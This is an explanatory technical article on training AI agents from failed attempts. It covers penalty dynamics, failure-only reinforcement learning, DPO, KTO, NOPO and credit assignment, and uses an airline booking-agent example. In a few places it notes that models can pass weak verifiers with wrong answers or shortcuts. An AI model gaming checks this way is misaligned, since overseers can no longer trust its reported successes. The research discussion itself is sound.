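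An airline that has only its logs can use NAT, SRFT or AgentHER, but all three train the agent to imitate parts of the failed record, so a single labelling error can teach it to cancel bookings. Methods that rerun the task are safer in this respect, because training rewards the agent only when it succeeds. They still depend on the verifier, which has to check that the agent followed the policy and had the customer's consent, as well as checking the final itinerary.

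## What does penalising a failed attempt do to the model?

A penalty makes the failed action less likely, and most of the probability it frees goes to the action the model already ranked second, whether or not that action is right. In mathematics, some models have improved after training only on their own mistakes, while others have got worse. Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks without tools or customers. Methods that pair a failure with a better answer have more predictable effects, because they also show the model what to do instead.

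### Where the probability goes

A language model gives each possible next token v a score z(v), called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σᵤ exp z(u)

Suppose the model chose y and the attempt failed, so training lowers p(y). Differentiating the formula shows how p(y) depends on each logit. Its slope is p(y)(1 − p(y)) for the failed token's own logit and −p(y)p(v) for the logit of any other token v. A training step of size η moves each logit against its slope:

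Δz(y) = −η · p(y) · (1 − p(y))

Δz(v) = +η · p(y) · p(v)

Penalising a failed attempt makes each token in it less likely and raises every alternative to that token in proportion to the alternative's existing probability. Zhu and colleagues derive formulas for this effect in failure-only training on mathematics.

For the lost booking, assume that each action at step 5 is a single token and that the probabilities were as follows. With η = 1, one penalty has this effect:

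| Action at step 5 | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_reservation` (failed) | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.41 |
| `update_reservation_flights` | 0.30 | +0.150 | 0.37 |
| `transfer_to_human_agents` | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 |
| Another flight search | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 |

The second choice gets about 73% of the freed probability, and in this example it is the right call. If the transfer had been second, the same penalty would mostly have taught the agent to hand customers over to staff. Further failures could then make the transfer less likely too, and training might eventually reach the right call. But this would be slow if the right call started with a very low probability. At 0.001, its logit would rise by only 0.0005.

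A penalty barely lowers the probability of a confident mistake. The product p(y)(1 − p(y)) is 0.25 when p(y) is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p(y) is 0.99. If the agent had been 98% likely to cancel, one penalty of the same size would have left it about 97.9% likely to. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because failed attempts are full of ordinary grammar and phrasing that the model should keep. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) treats it as a weakness, because a uniform penalty on a task with no successes does almost nothing about confident errors. Both are right, because the formula depends only on probability and so protects good grammar and a confident cancellation alike. The weakness matters in practice because Yeo and colleagues found that confident mistakes tend to recur.

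*ResRL* (2026) points out that penalising a whole attempt also lowers the probability of the good steps it shares with successful attempts. Suppose all eight attempts in the booking-correction group, two of which succeeded, began by looking up the reservation. Under GRPO, the two successes push that step up by 1.73 each and the six failures push it down by 0.58 each, which cancels out. If the developer trains only on the failures, nothing offsets the six penalties, though the agent's high confidence in the step partly protects it from them.

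### Training on failures alone

To separate the effects of rewards and penalties, Zhu and colleagues trained models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. Each model attempted each problem eight times. One version learned only from the right answers, another only from the wrong ones, and others learned from both, using PPO or GRPO.

They measured the results with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is

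pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the booking correction, with two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable. A high pass@256 means only that a right answer is somewhere within its range.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set:

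| Training | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 94.7% | 96.3% |

With one try per problem, failure-only training came within a point of PPO, although it never directly rewarded a right answer. With 256 tries it did exactly as well as the untrained model, so on this test it seems to have made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, without enabling it to solve new problems. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, it beat the untrained model at 256 tries by 53.3% to 46.7%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

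Success-only training has the opposite weakness. With 256 tries, the model solved 5.7 percentage points fewer problems than before training. This happens because a reward flips the signs in the formulas, which raises the probability of the sampled answer and lowers that of every other answer, including other right answers. Suppose the transfer to a human would also have been acceptable at step 5. Rewarding `update_reservation_flights` once would lower the transfer's probability from 0.15 to about 0.14, whereas penalising the cancellation raised it to 0.17. Over thousands of attempts, rewards concentrate probability on the few solutions the model found early. Zhu and colleagues tracked this using *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. Entropy dropped quickly in success-only training but stayed close to its original level in failure-only training.

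Rewarding successes and penalising failures have different effects largely because the model learns from just eight attempts per problem. If training could use every possible attempt, the two methods would be identical, because every attempt either succeeds or fails, and lowering the total probability of failure raises that of success by the same amount. With only eight attempts, success-only training reinforces the right answers that happened to come up, which makes them more likely to come up again and other right answers less likely.

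An agent serving an airline's customer gets one try, so pass@1 is the better guide to how it will perform in service. Scores over many tries matter more during training, because a model whose range of attempts has become too narrow may stop producing successes it could learn from.

### When failures help and when they don't

Failure-only training worked especially well for a model that already had the ability it needed. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering, with that mode switched off. After failure-only training, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems in one try, almost as many as with the mode on (94.5%). Success-only training didn't improve the model.

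The result does not hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on a different set of mathematics problems with three models. Training on both successes and failures with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, improved all three. Training on one kind alone had mixed results:

| Model | Successes only | Failures only |
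|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Began guessing answers without reasoning | Made no steady progress and sometimes wrote garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

The first model's original training included a lot of reasoning, so its second-choice tokens were probably often sensible. In Qwen3-8B-Base, repeated penalties moved probability towards nonsensical tokens. But a strong starting model doesn't fully explain the difference, because failure-only training damaged even the third model, which was the best of the three at mathematics. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when they continued failure-only training for hundreds of steps.

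Tang and colleagues then varied the balance between rewards and penalties for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only the ratio seemed to matter, and penalties twice as strong as rewards gave the best results. To correct confident mistakes, they also doubled the penalty on the most probable fifth of the tokens in each failed attempt and gradually returned it to normal over 200 training steps. Without this extra penalty, their full method's average score with Qwen3-8B-Base on three mathematics tests fell from 53.2% to 50.8%. This suggests that some confident mistakes need a stronger penalty than usual. All these scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported.

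Failures have a clearer advantage over successes when the verifier's rejections are more reliable than its approvals. For example, an airline's check of the final itinerary can pass an agent that never got the customer's consent. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied such checks on programming, logic and mathematics tasks in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Of the programs that passed a small set of public tests, 20% to 67% were still wrong, depending on the benchmark and model, while every program that failed the tests was wrong.

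Their method, NOPO, never rewards an attempt for passing. It penalises failures and multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same task that passed. In the booking group, where two of eight attempts passed, each penalty would be a quarter of its full size. If all eight had failed, the penalties would be zero, because there would be no evidence that the model could produce a better attempt. The penalty also fades once a failed attempt has become less likely than it was under the original model.

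Across five benchmarks, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO using the same flawed verifiers. But the advantage came from repeated tries. These are the results on the two programming benchmarks where Xu and colleagues varied the number of tries:

| Benchmark and tries | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 try | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
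| CodeContests, 512 tries | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 try | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 512 tries | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

For an agent that gets one attempt, GRPO was better even though it rewarded many wrong programs. NOPO would be more useful for a system that can generate hundreds of candidates and has some way to pick the right one.

Training on tasks without a single right answer also seems to require successful attempts. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended questions. In one comparison, a language model judge gave the model's answers 0.783 after training only on successes and 0.544 after training only on failures. Failure-only training did better on two automatic measures, overlap with reference answers and relevance, and kept the answers more varied.

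None of these experiments tested an agent that serves customers. Most used a model that could already solve many of the problems it was given, and those problems had one right answer and a fairly reliable check. An airline agent takes many steps, can often reach a good outcome in more than one way, and may cause harm that the final check doesn't detect. The formulas still apply to each token it writes, but the gains seen on mathematics problems may not carry over.

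### Pairing a failure with a better answer

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) avoids some of the uncertainty about where the probability goes. It needs two answers to the same prompt x, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines how far training has raised or lowered an answer as

r(y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training and β controls how far the model can drift from it. The loss is

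L = − log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each update raises the better answer and lowers the worse one. Its strength is proportional to σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)), so the model learns most from pairs it still ranks the wrong way round. This weighting matters, because the paper reports that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

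For the lost booking, x would be the conversation up to step 4, y⁻ the cancellation and y⁺ the call to `update_reservation_flights`. An expert flag that names the right action supplies both y⁻ and y⁺. DPO doesn't guarantee that the right action becomes more likely, because the loss depends only on its probability relative to that of the wrong action. If the probability of the right call fell from 0.30 to 0.25 while that of the cancellation fell from 0.50 to 0.10, the loss would shrink and all the freed probability would go to other actions.

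If no expert is available, a developer can get the better answer from recorded expert work or a second attempt. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) turns expert trajectories into preferences between actions in the same situation. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, a small model trained this way reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) lets a programming agent retry a failed task with guidance, then pairs each correct attempt with an incorrect, unguided attempt at the same task. Because this method compares whole attempts, the rejected one may contain many good steps.

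Which failed attempts are used as negative examples also matters. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used DPO to further train three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each training pair contrasted one of the model's own correct solutions with either an ordinary wrong answer or a *plausible* one, which came from a separate model that the researchers had trained to reason convincingly towards a wrong answer.

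The table gives each model's average over seven benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages divide the total by eight:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong answers | Plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

Ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse. Plausible ones helped, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points, less than the paper's claimed 2.03% improvement, and the paper gives no margins of error. For the largest Qwen model, scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks. The direction of the effect is consistent across models, though, and it makes sense that a model learns little from errors it can already recognise. By this standard, the lost booking is a good negative example, because the agent was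 polite, its calls worked and its reasoning sounded sensible.

A further test by Di and colleagues shows that false labels can make a model worse. They trained the model that wrote the rejected solutions without rewarding it for reaching a wrong answer, so some of those solutions could be correct. DPO on the resulting pairs lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3% to 27.0%, whereas DPO with rejected answers that were actually wrong raised it to 34.5%. The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected solutions were correct, so the result doesn't show how many false flags an airline could tolerate.

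### Learning from labels without pairs

Most failures in a log have no matching success. *Kahneman-Tversky optimization*, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, needs only a label of good or bad for each attempt. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people judge gains and losses. Let r now be log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), without the β. The losses are

good attempt: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

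bad attempt: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

where z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from its original version. The model gets little credit for making a good answer more likely if it does so by changing everything at once. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable attempts count.

The paper recommends choosing weights so that the total weight on good attempts is between 1 and 1.5 times the total on bad ones. An airline with 100 successes and 1,000 failures would set λ_U, the weight on each failure, to 1 and λ_D, the weight on each success, to between 10 and 15. When avoiding harm matters more than producing good answers, the paper suggests giving the bad attempts the larger total weight.

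In one experiment on general chat data, the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and kept all the bad ones. With λ_D, the weight on each good answer, set to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained with DPO. This suggests that a developer can train a model with few successful examples. But the remaining good answers had a third more total weight than all the bad ones, so the experiment doesn't show that failures are enough on their own.

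DPO pushes hardest on pairs the model ranks wrongly, whereas KTO pushes hardest on attempts near the baseline z₀ and largely ignores those far from it in either direction. This protects the model from some false labels, but it can also cause KTO to ignore a true label that is hard to learn. According to the paper, DPO should therefore do better when preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory. An airline might use DPO for failures that a specialist has corrected and KTO for those with only a customer's verdict.

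At least one study of agents used KTO because good preference pairs were hard to construct. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), language model agents interact over many turns in a simulated New York, and an agent might refuse harmful advice at first but follow it later. Many turns have no single right response, so the researchers labelled whole trajectories. These labels suited KTO, but the researchers didn't compare it with DPO or PPO, so the study doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

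In its default form, KTO gives every bad attempt the same λ_U, so a lost booking counts no more than a misquoted baggage fee.

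## What goes wrong when failures are the only signal?

An agent that learns only from failures can replace one mistake with another, lose good answers along with bad ones, and eventually get worse at tasks it could already do. These problems mostly come from how a language model distributes probability among its possible outputs. Developers have partial remedies for all of them, most of which add back some information about success, even if only a count of how many attempts passed a check.

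### When every attempt fails

Suppose the agent tries the booking correction eight times and fails every time, cancelling the reservation in five attempts and transferring the customer to staff in the other three. GRPO would provide no learning signal from this group because every advantage is zero. Failure-only training gives each attempt a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of all eight. But none of them contains the right call, and the probability they lose goes to other actions the agent was already likely to take.

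If the agent had no way to succeed, the penalties would not push the model in any useful direction. Failure-only training tries to reduce the total probability of failure, which would stay at 1 whatever the agent did. Each group would still change the model, but only by chance. An action sampled more often than its probability predicts would become less likely relative to one sampled less often than predicted.

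Xu and colleagues point out that a plain penalty also pushes hardest on groups where every attempt failed. A group of eight failures gets eight penalties, while a group with seven successes and one failure gets only one, even though its successes give the model something better to move towards. An expert flag that identifies the right call, or a successful retry, would supply the direction that the all-failure group lacks.

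### A penalty that never runs out

The imitation loss is −log π, where π is the probability the model gives to the example, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the model is certain to produce that example. Penalising a failure reverses the sign, and the loss then has no minimum, because log π falls towards minus infinity as the probability of the failure approaches zero.

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that the slope of this loss also grows without bound. A failed attempt with a negative reward r contributes −r log π, where π is the probability the model assigns to that attempt. The slope of that term with respect to π is −r/π, so it gets steeper as the model gets better at avoiding the failure.

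That makes the danger look slightly worse than it is. Training changes the logits, and when a probability is tiny, a change in its logit hardly moves it. For a single token, this cancels the explosion and leaves a push on the logit of |r|(1 − π). The push doesn't explode, but it doesn't fade either. With r = −0.2, the value in the RIFT experiments, the numbers are:

| Probability of the failed token | Slope with respect to the probability | Push on the logit | Push on the logit with RIFT |
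|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.200 | 0.00002 |

The last column shows RIFT's remedy, which keeps the logarithm for successes but penalises the probability itself for failures. The penalty can therefore never exceed 0.2, and the push fades as the failure becomes rare. The worked example in the previous section uses this kind of penalty. A developer would have to apply it token by token, because an attempt of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, and a penalty on that total would do almost nothing.

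RIFT did better than training on successes alone in all six combinations of three small models and two sets of mathematics problems. Its average score across seven benchmarks was 1.8 to 11.4 percentage points higher. Some of this gain may come from RIFT's learning rate, which was one-fifth of the rate used for the successes-only models. RIFT always trained on successes as well as failures, so the experiment shows only that bounded penalties are useful alongside successes.

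Reinforcement learning often limits penalties in another way. In Zhu and colleagues' failure-only training, the penalty stops lowering a token's probability once that probability has fallen by 20% since the model produced the attempt. But this limit resets with every new batch of attempts, so it restricts how fast a probability can fall but not how far.

### How penalties can feed the model's favourite

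A push that never fades does most damage when a developer keeps penalising something the agent has almost stopped doing. Suppose earlier training has cut the probability of cancelling at step 5 to 0.001, and the agent's favourite action is now to transfer the customer to staff. The developer goes on training with old records of lost bookings. Each penalty on the logarithm changes the logits by

Δz(cancel) = −η · (1 − p(cancel))

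Δz(v) = +η · p(v)

where v is any other action. With η = 1, a much larger step than real training would take, the probabilities change as follows:

| Action at step 5 | Before | After 1 penalty | After 5 penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer_to_human_agents` | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.970 |
| `update_reservation_flights` | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| Another flight search | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.004 |
| `cancel_reservation` (penalised) | 0.001 | 0.0002 | below 0.000001 |

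The first penalty lowers the cancellation's probability by less than 0.001 but raises the transfer's by 0.08. Almost all of that gain comes from the correct call and the flight search, neither of which was penalised. The penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, so the logit of the most likely alternative, here the transfer, rises most, and the others become less likely relative to it.

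Training can shift probability towards the output a model already produces most often, a problem called the *squeezing effect*. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes it to badly applied penalties. It can happen even when training includes better answers. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, used DPO to train Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of the preferred answers also fell, by 11.90, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. DPO's loss still improved because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which widened.

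Their remedy is to weaken the penalty when the rejected answer is already unlikely. They multiply its term in the loss by

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. At s = 0.20 the term keeps 99% of its strength, and at s = 0.02 it keeps about 2%. With this gate, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose by 1.17 instead of falling. The gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by 8.48, compared with 14.45 under ordinary DPO, so the gate gives up some separation to protect the good answers.

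Squeezing seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that failure-only training keeps a model's answers varied. The results probably differ mostly because the failed attempts come from different sources. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model made new attempts throughout training. An agent that cancels with probability 0.001 would do so about once in 1,000 new attempts, so training would rarely penalise cancelling. If the transfer was also wrong, it would appear in about 600 of those attempts and receive most of the penalties. Training on a file of old records has neither safeguard. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also links squeezing to penalties on outputs that the current model did not produce.

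*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that squeezing also occurs when a model learns from its own new attempts. Rewards first concentrate probability on a few successful paths. When one of those paths later fails, the penalty shifts most of its lost probability to other options that are already likely, and a valid but rare option may never come up again.

The argument is plausible, but their evidence for the size of the problem is weaker. They fed reference solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems into a model one token at a time. The solution's next token was the model's top choice 83.84% of the time and among its top eight 97.47% of the time. They conclude that relying on the top choice would lose about 16% of valid reasoning paths, but a lower-ranked token may just word the same step differently. Their loop also starts with rewards, so it is less of a concern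 for training that uses only failures.

The paper's method responds to each failure by raising the probabilities of the original model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the one that failed. The paper reports up to 6% better accuracy with one try than methods that keep the whole model close to its original version, and a recovery of 1.5% to 3.3% with many tries.

An airline should therefore check old failures against the current agent before training on them. If the agent now almost never cancels in this situation, further penalties for cancelling would do little to improve it and could make the correct action less likely.

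### Good answers that resemble bad ones

Penalties can also harm good answers directly, because a failed attempt often shares a lot with a successful one. Deng and colleagues measured this by having small models attempt maths problems eight times each and keeping the problems with both right and wrong attempts. For each problem, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and checked how much more likely the right answers had become.

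Some right answers barely gained, and others became less likely, although the update had rewarded them. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, many of these answers gained several times as much. Deng and colleagues call the problem *lazy likelihood displacement*. It occurs when

log π_after(y⁺) < log π_before(y⁺) + ε

where y⁺ is a right answer and ε is zero or a small positive number.

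The affected problems tended to have wrong attempts that were nearly right or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues' analysis attributes this to the fact that a penalty on a token in a wrong answer does most harm when the model's internal state at that point resembles its state somewhere in a right answer. The lost booking has this problem, since its first four steps could have come from a successful attempt. An attempt that changed the flight correctly but failed because a check expected a differently worded confirmation would have it too.

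Removing all penalties can also hurt performance. In one experiment, a model trained only on the rewards scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with GRPO, and some right answers gained more when training also penalised wrong ones. Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most hold back the right ones. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But the method finds these tokens by comparing wrong answers with right ones from the same group, so it can't help when failures are the only signal and good answers have no reward to offset the damage.

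### Training for too long

Zhu and colleagues found that training only on failures can work well at first but make the model worse after hundreds of steps. They avoided the decline with *Weighted-REINFORCE*, which gives each failure a reward of −1 but still reinforces successful answers with a small reward of 0.1.

The method did about as well as failure-only training on their three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failures only, 1 try | Weighted-REINFORCE, 1 try | Failures only, 256 tries | Weighted-REINFORCE, 256 tries |
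|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.7% | 76.6% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 60.9% | 62.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

The differences at 256 tries on AIME 2025 and AMC23 are one problem each, so stability is the better reason to use the small reward.

A later experiment suggests that a small reward doesn't always provide it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO but divided the advantages of successes by ten. They ran this twice with identical settings. One run stayed fairly stable, but the other collapsed after about step 78, and the number of problems on which every attempt failed eventually rose above 110.

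Both methods reduce the weight of successes by a factor of ten, but they balance successes and failures differently. Under Weighted-REINFORCE, successes gain influence as the model improves. If 90% of attempts succeed, the successes have a total weight of 0.09 per attempt and the failures 0.10, so they are nearly equal. GRPO already makes the two totals equal in every group that contains both, so dividing the advantages of successes by ten leaves successes with a tenth of the failures' influence, however good the model becomes. This difference could explain why Zhu and colleagues saw no decline, although neither paper tests it. The different outcomes could also be due to luck, since only one of Yu and colleagues' two runs collapsed.

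Yu and colleagues suggest another cause. Penalties on many different failures raise the logits of everything else, and a confident wrong answer might gain more from this than it loses from its own penalty. In the booking group with two successes, this could happen to a failed attempt whose probability is above about 0.19. But their derivation assumes that all eight attempts are different. An attempt that likely would often come up more than once and be penalized each time, so the explanation seems incomplete.

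Their remedy is to give successes more weight as the model succeeds more often. On MATH, they multiply each success's advantage by the share of attempts in the batch that succeeded, so if 40% succeed, successes get 40% of their normal weight. This change alone raised accuracy from GRPO's 76.5% to 77.6% with one try, and from 95.0% to 97.0% with 256 tries.

### Trusting only the rejections

Some apparent successes are false, which is the best argument against always rewarding success, even given the problems above. Xu and colleagues call a verifier *one-sided* when its rejections are reliable but its approvals are not, as with an airline's check of the final itinerary.

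They measured this for three kinds of verifier, using answers from two small models:

| Verifier | Approved answers that were wrong | Rejected answers that were wrong | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few public tests for a program | 20–67% | 100% | 82–91% |
| Checks on the format and allowed values of a logic puzzle's answer | 73–78% | 100% | 35–56% |
| The model looking for errors in its own mathematics | 44–46% | 96–97% | 9–13% |

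Rewarding every approved answer would reinforce many wrong ones, including shortcuts that pass the check. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), a method from Xu and colleagues, therefore uses approvals only to set how strongly it penalises rejected attempts.

NOPO also gives the penalty a stopping point. It borrows this from *negative preference optimization* (NPO), a method for making models forget unwanted material. The loss for a rejected attempt y is

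L = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β)

where π₀ is the model before training. Unlike log π, this loss can't fall below zero. The strength of its push on log π starts at 1 and fades as the attempt becomes less likely than it was originally. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the push has halved when the attempt is about 59,000 times less likely. That sounds extreme, but an attempt of 1,000 tokens gets there when each token is only about 1% less likely.

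NOPO addresses the lack of direction by multiplying each penalty by the share of attempts that were approved. In the booking group, where two of the eight attempts were approved, this cuts the total weight of the six penalties from 6 under plain NPO to 1.5. If all eight attempts fail, the total drops from 8 to 0. The total is largest when half the attempts are approved, because such a group contains both failures to avoid and plausible alternatives.

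In the pass@16 comparison from the previous section, Weighted-REINFORCE averaged 50.7%, closer than GRPO to NOPO's 52.9%. That comparison tested the models on the same problems used in training, although training used only the weak verifiers. A separate test is more convincing because it used new problems. After training on the programming benchmark CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5% on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7% for the original model and 23.3% for GRPO.

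The weighting accounts for only part of the gain. In another comparison, the original model averaged 32.8% pass@16 on programming benchmarks it had not trained on. Plain failure-only training raised this to 38.7%, NPO to 38.5% and NOPO to 41.4%. Plain failure-only training therefore achieved about two-thirds of NOPO's improvement.

NOPO also made the verifier's approvals more reliable. On CodeContests, the share of approved programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% before training to 16.6% after. GRPO increased this share, as one would expect if it was rewarding wrong programs that passed the tests.

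But NOPO needs a verifier that catches a reasonable number of failures. When the model checked its own mathematics and missed about nine in ten wrong answers, NOPO's pass@16 was 0.9 points higher than GRPO's for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other. NOPO also doesn't fully solve the long-run decline. Xu and colleagues limited training to 150 steps and warn that methods dominated by penalties can become unstable if training continues. When a model's choices started to become too random, they went back to the last version saved before then.

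### What this means for an agent with one try

Whether NOPO beats GRPO depends on how many tries the model gets. On CodeContests, GRPO led by about ten points with one try, but only by 40.7% to 40.6% with four. With eight tries, NOPO led by 45.8% to 42.4%. With 512 tries, the NOPO-trained model solved 120 of the 122 problems that the original model could solve, plus 40 others.

An airline's agent gets only one try at cancelling a booking, so it can't make 512 attempts and keep the best. On this evidence, such an agent should also learn from successes, even if the verifier approved some of them wrongly. That conclusion is safest when most approvals are right, because Xu and colleagues report one-try results only for the two benchmarks with the most reliable approvals, where 21% and 24% of approved programs were wrong. GRPO's lead might shrink or disappear when most approvals are wrong, as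 they were for the logic puzzles.

The agent could get some of the benefit of several tries by drafting four or eight possible actions before it changes the booking. It would then need a way to choose among them. A check that only detects violations of the airline's policy could rule out the cancellation, but it could not show that any of the remaining actions was right.

Failure-only training might also be useful as an early stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest using it before ordinary reinforcement learning, because it improves accuracy without narrowing the model's range of answers. An airline could try this in a simulator and then reward only successes that a specialist or a stricter check had confirmed. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this sequence.

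## Which steps of a long task should take the blame?

Training usually spreads the blame for a failed attempt evenly over its steps, so sound steps and attempts to fix a mistake get the same penalty as the mistake. On long tasks, these penalties can add up to a net penalty on using tools, and one study links this to a decline in performance during training. Developers can offset the net penalty, or compare a failed attempt with a successful one to find the decision where they diverged. Both approaches have improved small agents, but nobody seems to have compared them with training on critical steps that experts marked.

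### How much a step contributed

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to an attempt's result. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that a single final verdict gives less information about each step as attempts get longer, and agents' attempts often take 10 to 100 steps or more.

Zhang defines a step's credit by comparing the agent's action with an alternative from the same point:

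credit = average reward after the action taken − average reward after the alternative

Suppose a developer restores the simulated booking to its state after step 4 and lets the agent continue eight times after cancelling and eight times after calling `update_reservation_flights`. If no attempt succeeds after the cancellation and seven succeed after the update, cancelling has a credit of −0.875. Swapping the airports at step 2 would have a credit near zero, because the agent usually notices the mistake and searches again. GRPO would give both steps −0.58.

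A step's credit depends on which alternative it is compared with. If the verifier also fails attempts that transfer the customer to staff, cancelling has zero credit relative to a transfer.

The developer has to restore the booking database as well as the conversation. Zhang proves that if a log omits something that influenced both the action and the result, it can be impossible to tell from the log even whether a step's credit is positive or negative.

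Rerunning every step of every attempt takes a lot of compute, so many methods use estimates that need less. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) lists several, including comparing attempts that passed through the same state, training a model to estimate progress, and asking a language model to judge. Zhang treats estimates from trained models and judges as proxies until someone has checked them against real reruns.

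### How tool calls can get a net penalty

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies training that doesn't distinguish between steps when assigning credit. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a Python tool, using a multi-step version of GRPO. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 38.95% after 200 updates, then fell to 26.64% after 500. A reference model without tools scored 35%.

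The model kept using its tool, but its calls got worse:

| | Updates 1–200 | Updates 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used the tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |

This version of GRPO computes the mean reward and standard deviation over steps instead of attempts, so an attempt with six steps counts six times. Every token then gets its attempt's advantage. Adding up the advantages of all the *tool tokens*, the tokens that make up tool calls, gives

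total tool credit = M · σ · (m⁺ − m⁻)

where M is the number of steps in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool tokens per step in successful and failed attempts. The total is negative whenever failed attempts contain more tool tokens per step, even if most attempts succeed.

For example, take two successful attempts with two steps each and 10 tool tokens per step, and one failed attempt with six steps and 30 tool tokens per step. Four of the ten steps belong to successes, so the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49:

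| Attempt | Steps | Tool tokens | Advantage | Tool credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 2 | 20 | +1.22 | +24.5 |
| Second success | 2 | 20 | +1.22 | +24.5 |
| Failure | 6 | 180 | −0.82 | −147.0 |
| Total | 10 | 220 | | −98.0 |

Two of the three attempts succeeded, but training would penalise tool calls overall. In the researchers' training run, the total was negative in 80.8% of batches.

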